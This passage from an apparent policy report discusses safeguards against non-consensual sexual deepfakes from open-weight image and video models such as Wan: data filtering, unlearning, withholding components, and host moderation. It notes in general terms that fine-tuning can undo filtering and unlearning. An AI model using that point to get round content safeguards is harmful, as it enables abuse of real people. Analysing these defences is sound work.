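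Filtering may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity, since one quoted user complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists as well as nudity. Either way, people who wanted sexual images largely avoided the filtered model, though they may have made just as many with version 1.

Wan is a less encouraging example. Alibaba reports that it scored all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material, yet Wan seems to have produced about two-thirds of the videos on the 4chan board. Alibaba has not published how strict the filter was and did not reply to Kamachee and colleagues' questions, so the filter may have been weak. Even a strict filter might have failed because, as Cui and colleagues point out, users can fine-tune Wan to make sexual content. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could generate child sexual abuse material even after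 their training data had been filtered.

Another approach is to make a model resist fine-tuning. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to lose an ability, and some are designed to make the ability hard to restore. Kamachee and colleagues describe most unlearning methods as brittle, though they cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. But 2,500 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, may take only hours on a good home computer. Researchers have tested unlearning mainly on image models, and much less on video.

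A developer can also leave out a function. For example, the publisher of a speech model could include a few fixed voices but withhold the component that copies a new voice from a recording. Kamachee and colleagues mention the related option of publishing some layers of a model and running the rest on the developer's own servers. The developer would keep some control, but users would lose much of the privacy and independence of having the whole model. It is unclear how long either measure would work, since outsiders could try to train the missing part themselves.

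OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking capabilities after fine-tuning it. None of the technical reports on the ten video models mentions a similar test for sexual content.

### Whether friction reduces harm

None of these safeguards will stop a person with enough time and skill. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the safeguards still reduce harm, because many people who make fakes are not that determined. Many are teenagers, and a boy who would fake a nude of a classmate in two minutes may not spend a weekend learning to fine-tune a model. They compare this with online piracy, citing research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though people could still find the material elsewhere.

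The comparison is imperfect because someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, whereas a nude of a classmate has no legitimate substitute. People might therefore search harder, or they might give up.

Users re-uploaded thousands of the models removed under Civitai's ban, and an archive keeps others available, so removal does not stop people who know where to look. This only partly tests the friction argument, which concerns people who do not know. A more serious problem for the argument is that unskilled people can get skilled people to make fakes for them. Someone who posts a request on 4chan needs no software, and Cui and colleagues note that some nudification services charge as little as $0.06 a picture. A safeguard that stops 99% of hobbyists may therefore prevent far fewer than 99% of the fakes.

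But skilled makers seem to leave many requests on the board unanswered. Hardware is another obstacle. Cui and colleagues report that a version of Wan needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 8 for the image model SDXL. These obstacles probably prevent some abuse, but nobody has measured how many would-be makers give up.

### What model hosts can do

Because one fine-tuned variant can serve thousands of people, the sites that distribute variants are a good place to intervene. Cui and colleagues found that 99.6% of the models on the archive they examined had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. They conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before publication, since copies are likely to survive later removal.

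Hosts can easily recognise some uploads, such as a variant named after an actress and posted with sexual sample pictures. They can also compare new files with those they have already removed, though a small change to a file would defeat an exact match. Other uploads are harder to judge. In January 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words such as "teen" and "petite", which people often associate with abusive models. They got more than 26,000 results, but caution that such a word does not prove what a model is for.

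A host could run a suspicious model on AI-generated portraits of adults to see whether it undresses them. This would take computing time and staff, and the host would still have to decide which general sexual models to allow.

Hosts that help users train models can intervene earlier. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024. A host that runs the training on its own servers can check beforehand whether the photographs all show the same real person and, if they do, ask for proof of consent.

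Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that support fake intimate imagery, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. A search engine can stop listing nudification sites, and a payment company can refuse to serve them. These measures move some of the work from victims to companies that can act against many pictures at once. But Ding and colleagues warn that when images, models or apps are removed one at a time, new ones keep appearing.

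### What openness is worth

Withholding a model or restricting access also has drawbacks, some of them for the people the restrictions are meant to protect. Research on safeguards relies on open weights, because outsiders cannot fully test whether a safeguard survives tampering unless they can tamper with the model. A charity that helps victims find copies of intimate pictures may not want to send those pictures to a company's servers, and with an open model it can run the search on its own machines.

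Defenders also need access. Project Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals, who still need its approval. A small hospital can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own network without anyone's approval. Fasano and colleagues criticise the model's weak safeguards but accept that its abilities can benefit defenders too.

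Open models also compete with hosted ones on price. Quartz (2026) reports that the American delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for some of its simpler AI work. DoorDash's researchers said that both Kimi and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models DoorDash had used before.

Solaiman's main concern about closed models is that they concentrate power. A few large companies, mostly in Western countries, set the rules for users everywhere, and the people a model harms rarely work for those companies. Rules about sexual content are a good example, because cultures disagree about what is acceptable and a filter may be unable to tell consensual material from abuse. A supplier can also change its terms or withdraw a hosted model, whereas a business with its own copy of the weights can keep using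 the model.

Restrictions sacrifice fewer of a model's benefits when the developer can separate the useful ability from the harmful one. This is very difficult in hacking, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Voice cloning is a mixed case. Someone losing their voice to illness may want a copy of it, but a developer could ask for proof that the recording is the user's own. Separation looks easiest for intimate imagery. A hospital, a programmer or a translator loses nothing if a model cannot make a sexual video from a stranger's photograph, though adults who want to make consensual sexual material do lose something.

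### When other developers publish anyway

One developer's restraint achieves less if people can easily switch to another developer's model. American businesses have switched readily. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China reported that companies from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. The companies investigated included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They used the models for tasks such as coding and helping customers.

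The committees' Republican chairmen regard this as a threat to national security. Their report argues for a policy, but its evidence that companies use the models comes partly from the companies' own documents and briefings. If legitimate businesses switch to save money, fraudsters whose accounts an American company has closed can presumably switch too. The committees want the United States to build its own open-weight models, so political pressure may lead to more open releases.

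The objection is even stronger for fake intimate videos, because people can keep using Wan whatever an American developer withholds. Restricting a model matters more when it is clearly better than the open ones. Mythos Preview was ahead of open models when Anthropic restricted it, and software makers gained about five months.

One developer's restraint may also influence others. After OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, another text model, GROVER, was also released in stages, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models. These examples do not show that OpenAI's decision caused the others, and Z.AI still published a model with weak safeguards after its delay in 2026.

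Kamachee and colleagues argue that early choices matter because later developers build on them. Developers could use the LAION-5B image collection for more than two years before its makers released a version cleaned of known child abuse material in August 2024. People still use models trained on the original. By the same reasoning, the developer of the most popular model has more influence than its imitators. If Alibaba filtered the next version of Wan thoroughly, people who make sexual fakes could keep using the current version, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1. But that version would fall further behind with each new release, unless somebody fine-tuned the newer models to make such images.

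Hosts can limit the spread of models even when the developer is abroad. Hugging Face and Civitai, which both distribute Alibaba's Wan or its variants, are American companies subject to American law. They can refuse to host sexual variants whatever Alibaba decides about the original. If they did, Alibaba could still distribute Wan itself, but the hobbyists who adapt it for sexual fakes would have to share their work elsewhere.
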